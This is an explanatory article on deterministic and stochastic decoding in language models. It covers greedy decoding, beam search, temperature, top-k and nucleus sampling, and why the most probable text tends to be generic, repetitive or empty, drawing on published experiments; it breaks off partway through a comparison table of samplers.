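# Stochastic and Deterministic Decoding in Language Models: Novelty, Diversity and the Risk of Generic or Unsafe Text

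## What does a decoder do, and what makes it deterministic or stochastic?

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A much simpler rule, called a decoder or decoding strategy, uses those probabilities to produce text. Deterministic decoders use a fixed calculation with no randomness, and the main ones look for text to which the model assigns a high probability. Stochastic decoders, or samplers, choose among the candidates at random, with likelier words chosen more often. The choice of decoder affects how varied the writing is and how far it departs from the model's training text. Researchers also disagree about which kind is "safer", a word that covers several different things.

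Changing only the decoder can produce a very different text. Hugging Face's tutorial *How to generate text* (2020) runs GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, on the opening "I enjoy walking with my cute dog" with different decoders. Under the simplest deterministic decoder, the narrator is "not sure if I'll ever be able to walk with my dog", and then the same sentence repeats. Under plain random sampling, the walk lasts all day and the story moves on to "staying in an unusual room".

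### Tokens, and the probability of a whole text

A language model produces text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, sometimes a hundred thousand or more. At each step, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts these scores into the next-token distribution, a set of positive probabilities that add up to one. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

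The decoder picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the decoder picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. People often describe this as predicting the next best word, a phrase Aboulalaâ (2026) objects to in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The model supplies only a distribution. Picking a word from it is a separate decision, and someone has to choose its goal.

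The same distributions also give a probability to a whole text. Multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, has a probability of 0.4, the two-token text has a probability of 0.20. Since no token's probability exceeds one, the product shrinks as the text grows, and even an ordinary paragraph has a tiny probability. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which ranks texts in the same order and avoids numbers too small for a computer to store.

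### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. With the four-word vocabulary above, it would write "all", append it, and then take the top token from the new distribution. It needs no settings and almost no computation. Jurafsky and Martin write that people don't use it in practice with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call it widely used in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, and cite Google's report on its Gemini models.

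Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, as a two-step example from the Hugging Face tutorial shows. After "The", the model gives "nice" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. The most probable word after "The nice" is "woman", at 0.4, and after "The dog" it is "has", at 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "nice" and then "woman", which gives a text with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It misses "The dog has", with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because it doesn't evaluate the words that could follow "dog".

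One could in principle check every possible text and keep the most probable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, though, there are about 10^94 texts of twenty tokens, so nobody does. Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, the beam width, instead of one. A beam of two handles the tree like this:

1. It keeps the two most probable openings, "The nice" (0.5) and "The dog" (0.4).
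2. It extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, which with 50,000 tokens makes 100,000 candidates, and multiplies out the probabilities.
3. It keeps the best two candidates, "The dog has" (0.36) and "The nice woman" (0.20), and discards the rest.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the texts have ended, then returns the one with the highest score. If the text stops here, that is "The dog has".

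The score is normally the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is −1.02 for "The dog has" and −1.61 for "The nice woman". Every further token adds another negative number, so the raw score favours short texts. To correct for this, programmers divide the score by the length of the text raised to some power; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the power between 0.6 and 1. For example, a four-token text in which every token has a probability of 0.75 has a total probability of 0.32, so its raw score is lower than that of a two-token text with a total probability of 0.36. When each score is divided by the length, the longer text scores higher, at −0.29 per token against −0.51.

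Beam search is not guaranteed to find the most probable text either. The Hugging Face tutorial says that it will always find a more probable text than greedy decoding, but that is too strong. Suppose a beam of two starts with X at 0.5 and Y at 0.4. The best continuation of X has a probability of 0.3, so that text falls to 0.15. Y has two continuations at 0.45 each, which give two texts at 0.18. These fill the beam, and the X text is dropped. Suppose also that the X text would have continued with a token at 0.9, while the best next token for either Y text is at 0.3. Greedy decoding keeps X and ends at 0.135, while beam search ends at 0.054. Most of the time, though, beam search does find the more probable text.

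### Sampling from the full distribution

Sampling replaces "take the largest" with a random draw. The rest of this explanation uses one small distribution, with five tokens called A to E:

A 0.40, B 0.25, C 0.15, D 0.12, E 0.08.

Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart. The target is a line of length one, divided into five pieces, each as long as its token's probability, with cuts at 0.40, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.92. The dart is a uniformly random number between zero and one. If it lands on 0.71, it hits the third piece, so the decoder adds C to the text, computes the new distribution and throws again. A has the largest piece, so the dart hits it most often, but on average 60 throws in 100 hit another piece.

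Drawing every token this way, from the model's unmodified distribution, is called pure sampling, random sampling or ancestral sampling. It is the only decoding method that produces each text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. In the two-step tree, a sampler would write "The dog has" in about 36 runs out of 100, "The nice woman" in about 20, and something else in the other 44 or so. Greedy decoding would write "The nice woman" all 100 times.

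Sampling usually produces a different sequence from greedy decoding in a text of more than a few tokens. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.40 at each of ten steps, a sampler would choose all ten of those tokens about once in 9,500 attempts.

Instead of drawing a token directly from the model's probabilities, generation software often uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to every logit and takes the token with the largest total. Aboulalaâ proves in a few lines that the resulting choices follow the model's probabilities exactly. Without the random numbers, the same procedure is greedy decoding, so in this form noise is the only difference between the two methods.

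A long text generated by pure sampling will eventually include an odd token, because most of the vocabulary is in the tail, the thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together have a substantial probability. The three standard controls all address this by changing the distribution before a token is drawn.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Temperature is a number T by which the program divides every logit before it applies softmax:

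$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Here z is the logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits and sharpens the distribution, while a temperature above 1 narrows them and flattens it. Dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is one. At T = 0.5 that means squaring. The squares of the five probabilities are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0144 and 0.0064, and dividing each by their sum, 0.2658, gives about 0.60, 0.24, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. Token A's probability has risen from 0.40 to about 0.60, and E has gone from one draw in twelve to about one in forty.

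No temperature above zero reduces a token's probability to zero. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one, so greedy decoding is the limiting case. At T = 0.1, token A already has a probability of 0.99. At very high temperatures, all tokens, including those in the tail, approach the same probability.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and samples one token. With k = 2, the probabilities of A and B rise from 0.40 and 0.25 to 0.62 and 0.38.

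Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, fixes the amount of probability to keep and lets the number of tokens vary. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced it. They define the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is at least p. To find it, go down the list from the top, adding as you go. At p = 0.8 the running total is 0.40, then 0.65, then 0.80, and there it stops, with three tokens. Dividing each by 0.80 gives 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. (Some descriptions say that the total must exceed p. Read literally, that would let in a fourth token here, because 0.80 does not exceed 0.80. With real probabilities, which rarely land on the threshold, the difference hardly matters.)

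| Setting | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Rounding leaves the two temperature rows a hundredth short of one.)

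On this distribution, top-k with k = 3 would give the same result as top-p at 0.8. Their results differ when the shape of the distribution changes from one step to the next, as it constantly does in real text. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.92, the figure used in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps only "Paris". Top-k with k = 40 also keeps 39 tokens that don't fit, and rescaling makes each of them slightly more likely than before. After "The story begins with", hundreds of continuations may be reasonable, and top-k with k = 40 discards most of them. Holtzman and colleagues report that the nucleus usually contains between one and a thousand tokens. Later samplers such as min-p set the cutoff differently.

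Developers often combine these controls, and the order affects the result. According to Aboulalaâ, the convention is to apply temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. On the five tokens, temperature 0.5 raises the combined probability of A and B to 0.84, so a nucleus at 0.8 contains only those two. If top-p is applied first, the nucleus contains three tokens, and C has a probability of 0.09 after temperature is applied. A reader who sees "temperature 0.5, top-p 0.8" in a paper therefore knows the decoder only if the software follows the usual order.

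### Where the line between the two kinds runs

Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, divide the common decoding methods into deterministic and stochastic algorithms, as does most of the literature. A decoder is stochastic if its procedure includes a random draw, and deterministic otherwise. With a deterministic decoder, the model and prompt determine the output, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as an advantage in work such as formal documents, where varying outputs could cause confusion. On real hardware, repeated runs can still differ for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. A sampler also repeats its output if the seed of its random number generator is fixed, but it is still stochastic because changing the seed can change the text.

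Deterministic and stochastic decoding are distinct in principle, but a stochastic decoder's settings can make it as close to deterministic as one likes. Top-k sampling with k = 1 is the same as greedy decoding. So is top-p sampling on the five-token example at any p up to 0.40, because the nucleus then contains only A. Readers therefore learn little from a report that someone "used sampling" unless it also gives the settings.

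A deterministic decoder does not always return the most probable text. Greedy decoding is deterministic, yet it can miss the most probable text even in a tree of two steps. Diverse beam search, a variant that Wiher and colleagues describe, splits the beam into groups and penalises a group for resembling earlier ones, so it deliberately accepts less probable text without using randomness. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a few dozen texts at random, scores the candidates by their average agreement with that sample, and returns the one with the best score. Wiher and colleagues class it as stochastic because the sample is random, although its final step is a search for the best candidate. Most of the evidence on variety and safety concerns simpler methods, with beam search and greedy decoding as the deterministic ones and temperature, top-k and top-p sampling as the stochastic ones.

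### Three meanings of "safe"

*Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2022) recommends deterministic decoding to people who want more generic but "safer" counter-narratives, which are non-aggressive replies that answer hate speech with reasons and facts. The paper's quotation marks around "safer" are warranted, because it uses the idea in two senses. At one point the "safest" texts are the most probable ones, and at another the safer choice is the one that yields suitable replies more reliably.

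Suitability, accuracy and harmlessness are separate properties of a text. A text is *suitable* if it fits the task and its guidelines, *accurate* if what it states is right, and *harmless* if it contains nothing toxic, biased or dangerous. Tekiroğlu and colleagues asked trained annotators to rate suitability on a five-point scale, based on how closely a reply related to the hateful post and how well it followed the guidelines for counter-narratives. As a proxy for harmlessness, they used an automatic toxicity score, which estimates how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable a text is. They did not directly measure whether replies were true.

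Suppose a post claims that migrants commit most of the crime in some town, and a charity's software drafts the answer "Migrants here have never broken the law." The draft is relevant and insults nobody, but it is almost certainly false, and a hostile reader will quickly point that out. Text can also be accurate but harmful, such as correct instructions for making a nerve agent.

The distinction matters for decoders because a high probability bears on the three properties in different ways. On accuracy, Aboulalaâ states that a high probability means a text is typical of the language, not that it is correct, since nothing in the training objective refers to the world. If a mistaken belief is common in the training text, the most probable answer may well be the mistaken one, and a decoder that searches for the most probable text will then return it every time. A sampler would vary its answers,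 but it can also draw a wrong answer when the most probable one is right. Evidence about one kind of safety therefore can't stand in for evidence about another.

### Diversity and novelty

Diversity and novelty, two advantages people claim for sampling, also need to be distinguished. Diversity is how much the outputs differ from one another, and novelty is how much an output differs from the model's training text.

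Diversity has two forms, each with its own test. The first test gives a model the same prompt many times and compares the answers. Greedy decoding scores zero on it because it always gives the same answer. The second gives the model many different prompts and checks whether the answers differ as much as the prompts do. A deterministic decoder can pass or fail this second test, and people who call its output generic usually mean that it fails. A common measure of diversity divides the number of distinct words, or distinct runs of two or three words, by the total number. The replies "they are our brothers" and "they are our neighbours" contain eight words, five of them distinct, for a score of 0.625. Tekiroğlu and colleagues compute a related measure, the repetition rate, across the whole collection of replies, so it captures stock phrases that recur from one reply to the next.

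The novelty measure is based on Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "The dog barks" and "the dog sleeps" share two words out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. The less a reply overlaps with the training replies, the more novel it is.

Novelty and diversity do not imply each other. A system that copied a different sentence from its training text for each user would be diverse but not novel, and one that composed a single new sentence and sent it to everybody would be novel but not diverse. Measured novelty also depends on which training text is used for comparison. The models in the counter-narrative study were trained first on large general collections of text and then on 4,003 pairs of hateful posts and replies. If the comparison covers only those pairs, a sentence that GPT-2 had memorised from the 40 gigabytes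 of web pages in its original training would count as new.

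## Why does the most probable text come out generic and repetitive?

Greedy decoding and beam search rely on the assumption that the most probable text under a good model will also be good. This works for short answers, such as the name of a capital city, but fails for longer texts. The example of a biased coin shows why.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

If a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is the likelier result at every toss. The probability of that sequence is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^−23. Any one sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6^60 × 0.4^40, or about 5.9 × 10^−30, so all heads is about 11 million times as likely.

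If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, yet that sequence turns up about once in 10^22 attempts. Only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences have exactly 60, and together those have a probability of 8%. About 97 in 100 attempts give between 50 and 70 heads.

If a model predicts 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, greedy decoding will write "heads" every time, while sampling will write it about 60 times, in a different order on each run. The model has the coin's probabilities exactly right, so the repetition is not a training error. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which the coin would almost never produce. The same reasoning applies to text, although words depend on one another and tosses don't. Writers mostly use likely words and occasionally an unlikely one, so a long text with no unlikely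 words is very rare.

### Dull replies

The most probable reply to a message is often a stock phrase such as "I don't know", even when that phrase is rare in the training data. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and generated replies using beam search with a width of 200. The top reply to "what is your name" was "I don't know", with an average probability of about 0.40 per token. "My name is Robert" came much further down the list, at about 0.21. "I don't know" was also the top reply to "How old are you?" and "What are you doing?" Four stock phrases made up 32% of all replies, although only 0.45% of the training sentences contain "I don't know".

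The most probable reply can be generic even when most replies are specific, because the specific replies divide their probability among many alternatives. Suppose, as an invented example, that when film characters are asked their name, 20% say "I don't know" and 80% give a name, spread evenly over 100 names. Each name then has a probability of only 0.8%, so a decoder that looks for the most probable reply will answer "I don't know" every time, even though most of the characters gave a name.

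Li and colleagues call such replies "safe", by which they mean commonplace. "I don't know" rarely looks out of place, but as an answer to "what is your name" it is hardly suitable. Their remedy is to change what the decoder looks for. Instead of the reply T with the highest probability given the message S, it looks for

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \{\log P(T \mid S) - \lambda \log P(T)\}$$

where λ sets how heavily the decoder penalises replies that are common whatever the message. With λ = 1 the score depends on how many times likelier the message makes the reply. Take 0.45% as the overall probability of "I don't know". The question raises it to 20%, a factor of about 44. If "My name is Robert" makes up one line in 100,000 overall, the question raises it to 0.8%, a factor of 800, so Robert wins. This quantity is the mutual information between message and reply.

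The raw formula also rewards ungrammatical text, which has a low overall probability too. One working version therefore penalises only the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply. Another uses beam search to generate many candidates, then reorders them with a second network that estimates how probable the message is given the reply. On Twitter conversations, reordering raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to all words from 0.107 to 0.270. Judges who compared replies to 1,000 messages preferred reordering to plain beam search by an average of 0.11 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.14). However, Li and colleagues had told them to favour specific replies, so the comparison reflects specificity more than overall quality. An older phrase-based system had an even higher ratio of distinct word pairs, 0.351, but the judges liked it much less.

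### Loops

In longer passages, the most probable text is repetitive as well as dull. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, and compared the decoders by how probable their output was under the model. They measured this as perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric average of the token probabilities. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, or about 0.08 per token, and beam search had 1.48, or about 0.68 per token. At those averages, a 200-token passage from beam search is roughly 10^184 times as probable as a human one.

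| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages that end in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

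When GPT-2 used beam search to continue a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again. Wider beams produced fewer loops, defined as passages ending in a phrase repeated at least three times, but largely because the text was shorter. At beam widths of 64 and above, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the unicorn prompt without writing anything.

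Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase was repeated, the model gave the next repetition a higher probability. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, even ones picked at random. Once greedy decoding has written the same sentence a few times, the most probable token at every step is the one that continues another copy, so it keeps repeating the sentence. Sampling usually escapes the loop early, because it is likely to draw a different token before the probability of repeating climbs too high.

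People rarely write several highly predictable tokens in a row. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is intrinsic to language, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers avoid stating the obvious. If so, larger models with the same training objective are unlikely to fix the problem. Part of the gap in probability between human text and the most probable text may arise simply because any source with a real choice at each step produces text far less probable than the maximum. Grice's principle may explain why writers have so much choice.

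The last column of the table, HUSE, combines human and statistical evidence. For each sampling method, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 texts was, and a classifier then used those ratings and the model's probabilities to predict whether each text was written by a human or a machine. A score near one means that the classifier mostly failed. Top-p sampling did best, but its score of 0.97 is for a slightly less restrictive version of the sampler. Top-p and top-k give most tokens a probability of zero, which made their scores extremely low, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed in 10% of the full distribution before scoring them.

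### Human ratings rise with probability, then fall

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities, on a scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log probability up to −58.09, which for 30 tokens is a probability of about 0.14 per token, then fell as probability increased further, a pattern they call the likelihood trap.

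In one of their prompts, the writer complains that a company has changed its phone menu to push customers towards email. A continuation with a log probability of −229 is a string of broken names and addresses, and one at −23 mostly copies the prompt. One at −86 continues sensibly, guessing that the company is "just using that as an excuse". Its probability is about 0.06 per token, close to the human average that Holtzman and colleagues measured.

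Texts beyond the turning point have a combined probability of less than 0.5%, so a sampler almost never produces one, but maximising probability leads directly to them. The turning point is an average over one model and 100 texts, and Zhang and colleagues found that the usual range of probabilities varies considerably from prompt to prompt.

They also tested whether the trap was the only problem with high probability. Their "selective sampling" discards every text above the turning point and favours the more probable of the rest. Raters preferred text from ordinary samplers. In another test, raters preferred texts sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to plain samples *with the same total probability*. How the probability is spread across tokens therefore seems to matter, and a run of fairly likely tokens reads better than a mixture of near-certain and very unlikely ones.

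### The blank translation

Beam search is approximate, so its poor output may only mean that it missed the most probable text. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) tested this possibility for machine translation with an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. A text's probability only falls as the text grows, so the search can discard an unfinished translation and all its continuations once it is less probable than the best finished one found so far. Starting with the beam-search result as the score to beat rules out enough candidates to make a complete search feasible.

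A standard English–German model was tested on 2,169 English sentences, and for 51.8% of them its most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. BLEU scores word overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Exact search, which always finds the most probable text, scored 2.1, while beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable text for 57.7% of the sentences, and these misses raised its score.

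An empty translation can be more probable than a full one. A twenty-token translation with an average probability of 0.6 per token has a total probability of about 1 in 27,000. If the model gives the end token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the first step, the empty translation is more probable. Longer translations tend to have even lower totals, and the empty translation was the most probable output for almost all source sentences above 40 tokens.

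Ruling out empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, exact search tended to return text barely longer than this minimum. When they fixed the length to that of the beam-search result, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 on the sentences they could test, so the most probable translations were good when they were the right length.

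### Where the fault lies

Stahlberg and Byrne describe the blanks as a failure of the model. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) mostly blame the search for the most probable text, known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random translations of every test sentence. On news text, the distinct German and English translations in these samples covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average. For Nepali and Sinhala, the figure was below 1%. They argue that when probability is spread this thinly, the most probable translation is "essentially arbitrary".

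Like the all-heads sequence, the blank translation ranked first but was almost never drawn. Depending on the system, it appeared at least once in 1,000 draws for between 3% and 33% of the test sentences, and for those sentences it appeared about 1.2 times on average. On sentences held out from the training text, random samples matched the lengths and word patterns of human translations fairly well. Beam-search output matched them less closely and was usually too short.

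Much of the dispute is about whether a model is wrong to give a blank translation a probability of one in a thousand. This seems like an error if a good model should rank every decent translation above a blank, but it seems harmless, and could even be correct, if the model's job is to spread its probability as human translators would. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that contaminated training data can make a bad text the most probable one even without any modelling error. If one training pair in 1,000 has a blank translation by mistake, a perfect model gives blanks a probability of 0.001, and a long sentence may have thousands of good translations that are each less probable than that. When they searched only among texts of a given length, the most probable ones were more fluent and closer to the topic.

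The coin example shows only that the most probable text will be unusual, and an unusual text can still be good, as Stahlberg and Byrne's length-matched translations were. Random samples aren't necessarily good either. The average sample from Eikema and Aziz's systems scored 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, against 28.6 for beam search. They respond that a single sample was never meant to be the final choice, and that using minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among many samples roughly matches beam search.

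Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, look for the objective that beam search optimizes. They start with the objective of finding the most probable text and add a penalty at every step, equal to the square of the gap between the chosen token's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) and the lowest surprisal available. They prove that as the weight on this penalty grows, the best text under the new objective becomes the one that greedy decoding finds. A version of the objective for sets of texts yields beam search.

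The blank translation in the example above shows the effect. Its surprisal is 9.2, against 10.2 for the twenty-token sentence, so the blank has the better (lower) score. But all of its surprisal comes at one step, where the most likely token had a surprisal of only 0.5. Adding the squared gap, about 76, with a weight of one raises the blank's score to about 85. The sentence stays at 10.2 if it uses the most likely token at every step.

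Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis in psycholinguistics that speakers spread information evenly across a sentence, and their experiments fit it. On 1,000 test sentences, ordinary beam search scored 36.42 BLEU at a width of 5, 32.83 at 100 and 14.66 at 500, while the best of their modified objectives still scored 36.35 at 500. But evenness alone doesn't make writing good, since a repeating loop is as even as text gets, and human text in the GPT-2 experiments was less even than beam-search text. Meister and colleagues point out that the hypothesis compares ways of saying the same thing. In translation the source sentence keeps the content roughly fixed, but a story prompt doesn't.

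### Why beam search still worked for translation

A sentence to be translated has few acceptable outputs, and much of the probability can be concentrated on them. This is closer to tossing the coin 20 times with a 0.99 chance of heads. All heads is still the most probable sequence, but it now comes up 82% of the time. Similarly, Eikema and Aziz found that on text like the training data, the beam-search translation was among 1,000 random samples for 54% to 92% of sentences. On Nepali and Sinhala test text unlike the training data, that fell to 5% to 8%.

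Wiher and colleagues compared the same decoders across several tasks and found that the link between probability and quality depends on the task. Highly probable text was good in translation but bad in story writing. In translation, a narrow beam also misses the empty or incomplete outputs that a thorough search would find. Engineers who had spent years on translation lost both advantages when they applied beam search to chatbots and stories.

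### Loops in current models

Most of these experiments used models that are now small and old, and better training has reduced the problem without removing it. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions. But all of the open reasoning models they tested, which write out long chains of working before they answer, looped at low temperature on problems from a US high-school mathematics competition. They counted an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. By this measure, 76% of answers looped for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion.

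Their most informative comparison is between a small "student" model and the larger "teacher" whose answers it learned from. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. The coin argument applies equally to both, so it can't explain the difference, and Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and repeats earlier steps 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, it gives each of the five a probability of 14%. Repeating earlier steps, at 30%, is then the most probable choice, and greedy decoding makes it every time. The names in the dialogue example lost to "I don't know" in the same way, although the variety there was real and the student's comes from errors in learning.

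Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions, and the networks looped heavily at low temperatures. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, both in the puzzle and in the real models, but the students' answers were still longer than the teacher's. They therefore regard raising the temperature as a stopgap.

Researchers have not settled how much of the repetition comes from repetitive training text and how much from circuits in the network that copy earlier passages. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) attributes this uncertainty to a shortage of evidence across many independently trained models, since researchers who vary the training text have to train their own models. Some newer loops also escape the usual filters, such as those *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes, in which reasoning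 models repeat an argument in different words. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of outputs from models given no set topic, from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for Qwen's.

Sampling doesn't completely prevent repetition either. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found that under default settings Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its answers to prose prompts and 16% of its answers to prompts for structured output such as lists and records. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 0% and 21%.

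Top-p sampling can make a loop inescapable. With top-p set to 0.9, once the loop's next token reaches a probability of 0.9, the sampler keeps only that token and cannot draw another. In tests that repeated passages up to 200 times, between 71% and 100% of the passages became locked in this way at every token, while none did under pure sampling. With a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a probability of 0.823 is enough to lock the loop.

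Many programs therefore penalise tokens that have already appeared. A fixed penalty only raises the threshold, for example from 0.9 to 0.961 when one is subtracted from the repeated token's logit. Stronger penalties damage ordinary text. In the models tested by *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a repetition penalty of 1.30 turned the refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus", because "that" had already appeared.

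## What does nucleus sampling cut off, and do newer samplers cut better?

Searching for the most probable text leads to blanks and loops, while sampling from the model's full distribution risks drawing tokens from the tail that don't belong. Suppose the chance of such a draw is 0.5% at each step. A 200-token text then avoids them all with a probability of 0.995^200, or about 0.37, so about 63% of such texts contain at least one. At 1,000 tokens the figure is over 99%. If the risk per step were 0.05%, fewer than 10% of 200-token texts would contain one. Nucleus sampling and its successors lower the risk by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw, but they put the cutoff in different places.

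### How one token spoils the rest

An ordinary sampler never goes back to correct a token. The model computes every later distribution from the whole text so far, including any odd token, and usually continues as though that token were intended.

The damage from sampling is easiest to measure in arithmetic. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) took 100 word problems that Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B had solved correctly with greedy decoding, and examined the steps where the most probable token was a number. For each step they computed the "sampling risk", the accuracy of greedy decoding from that point minus the expected accuracy if one token is sampled and the rest are chosen greedily. In one problem the model had reached "So the cleats cost". Continuing with 20 led to the correct total, 115, while continuing with 30 led to 105, even though every later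 token was again the most probable one.

The 30 may not have come from the tail, since a wrong number can easily be the second most probable token. Cutoffs protect only against tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

### Why models misjudge the tail

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) explains why the tail probabilities are wrong and why a crude cutoff helps. If those probabilities were right, there would be little reason to cut anything, because rare tokens would turn up as often as they do in human writing.

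One cause is softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, even a token that could never come next. These errors are tiny, but they add up over a large vocabulary. If 40,000 impossible tokens each receive a probability of one in eight million, together they make up the 0.5% in the example above.

The other cause is the "softmax bottleneck". The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, then multiplies that list by a fixed table with one row per token to get the logits. In GPT-2 Large, the list has only 1,280 numbers for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the logits can't all vary independently. Suppose one token's row is the average of two others. Its logit is then always the average of theirs, so when both of those tokens are likely, it is likely too, even if it doesn't fit the text.

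Suppose the model never overestimates any token's probability by more than δ. A token that can't come next has a true probability of zero, so the model gives it at most δ. A cutoff that discards everything at or below δ therefore removes all such tokens, but it also removes rare legitimate ones.

Finlayson and colleagues therefore tried to identify the legitimate rare tokens. If training has fully minimised the model's error, the model's distribution $\hat{p}$ and the true distribution $p$ satisfy $W^\top \hat{p} = W^\top p$, where $W$ is the table of rows. Many distributions $p$ satisfy this equation. If all of them give a token a positive probability, the token can come next and the decoder can keep it, however small its probability under $\hat{p}$. In pilot tests, this method beat threshold methods on automatic and human ratings of open-ended text when the settings were close to greedy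 decoding. The method assumes that training has fully minimised the error, which is only approximately true of real models.

### Six ways to place the cutoff

Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens however the probabilities are spread, while the other rules in the table adapt to the distribution. p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and H is the entropy, or average surprisal, at that step. The last column applies each rule to the five tokens used earlier, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08.

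| Sampler | Tokens it keeps | Example setting | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable | k = 3 | A, B, C |
| Top-p | The fewest, from the most probable down, with $\sum p(v) \ge p$ | p = 0.8 | A, B, C |
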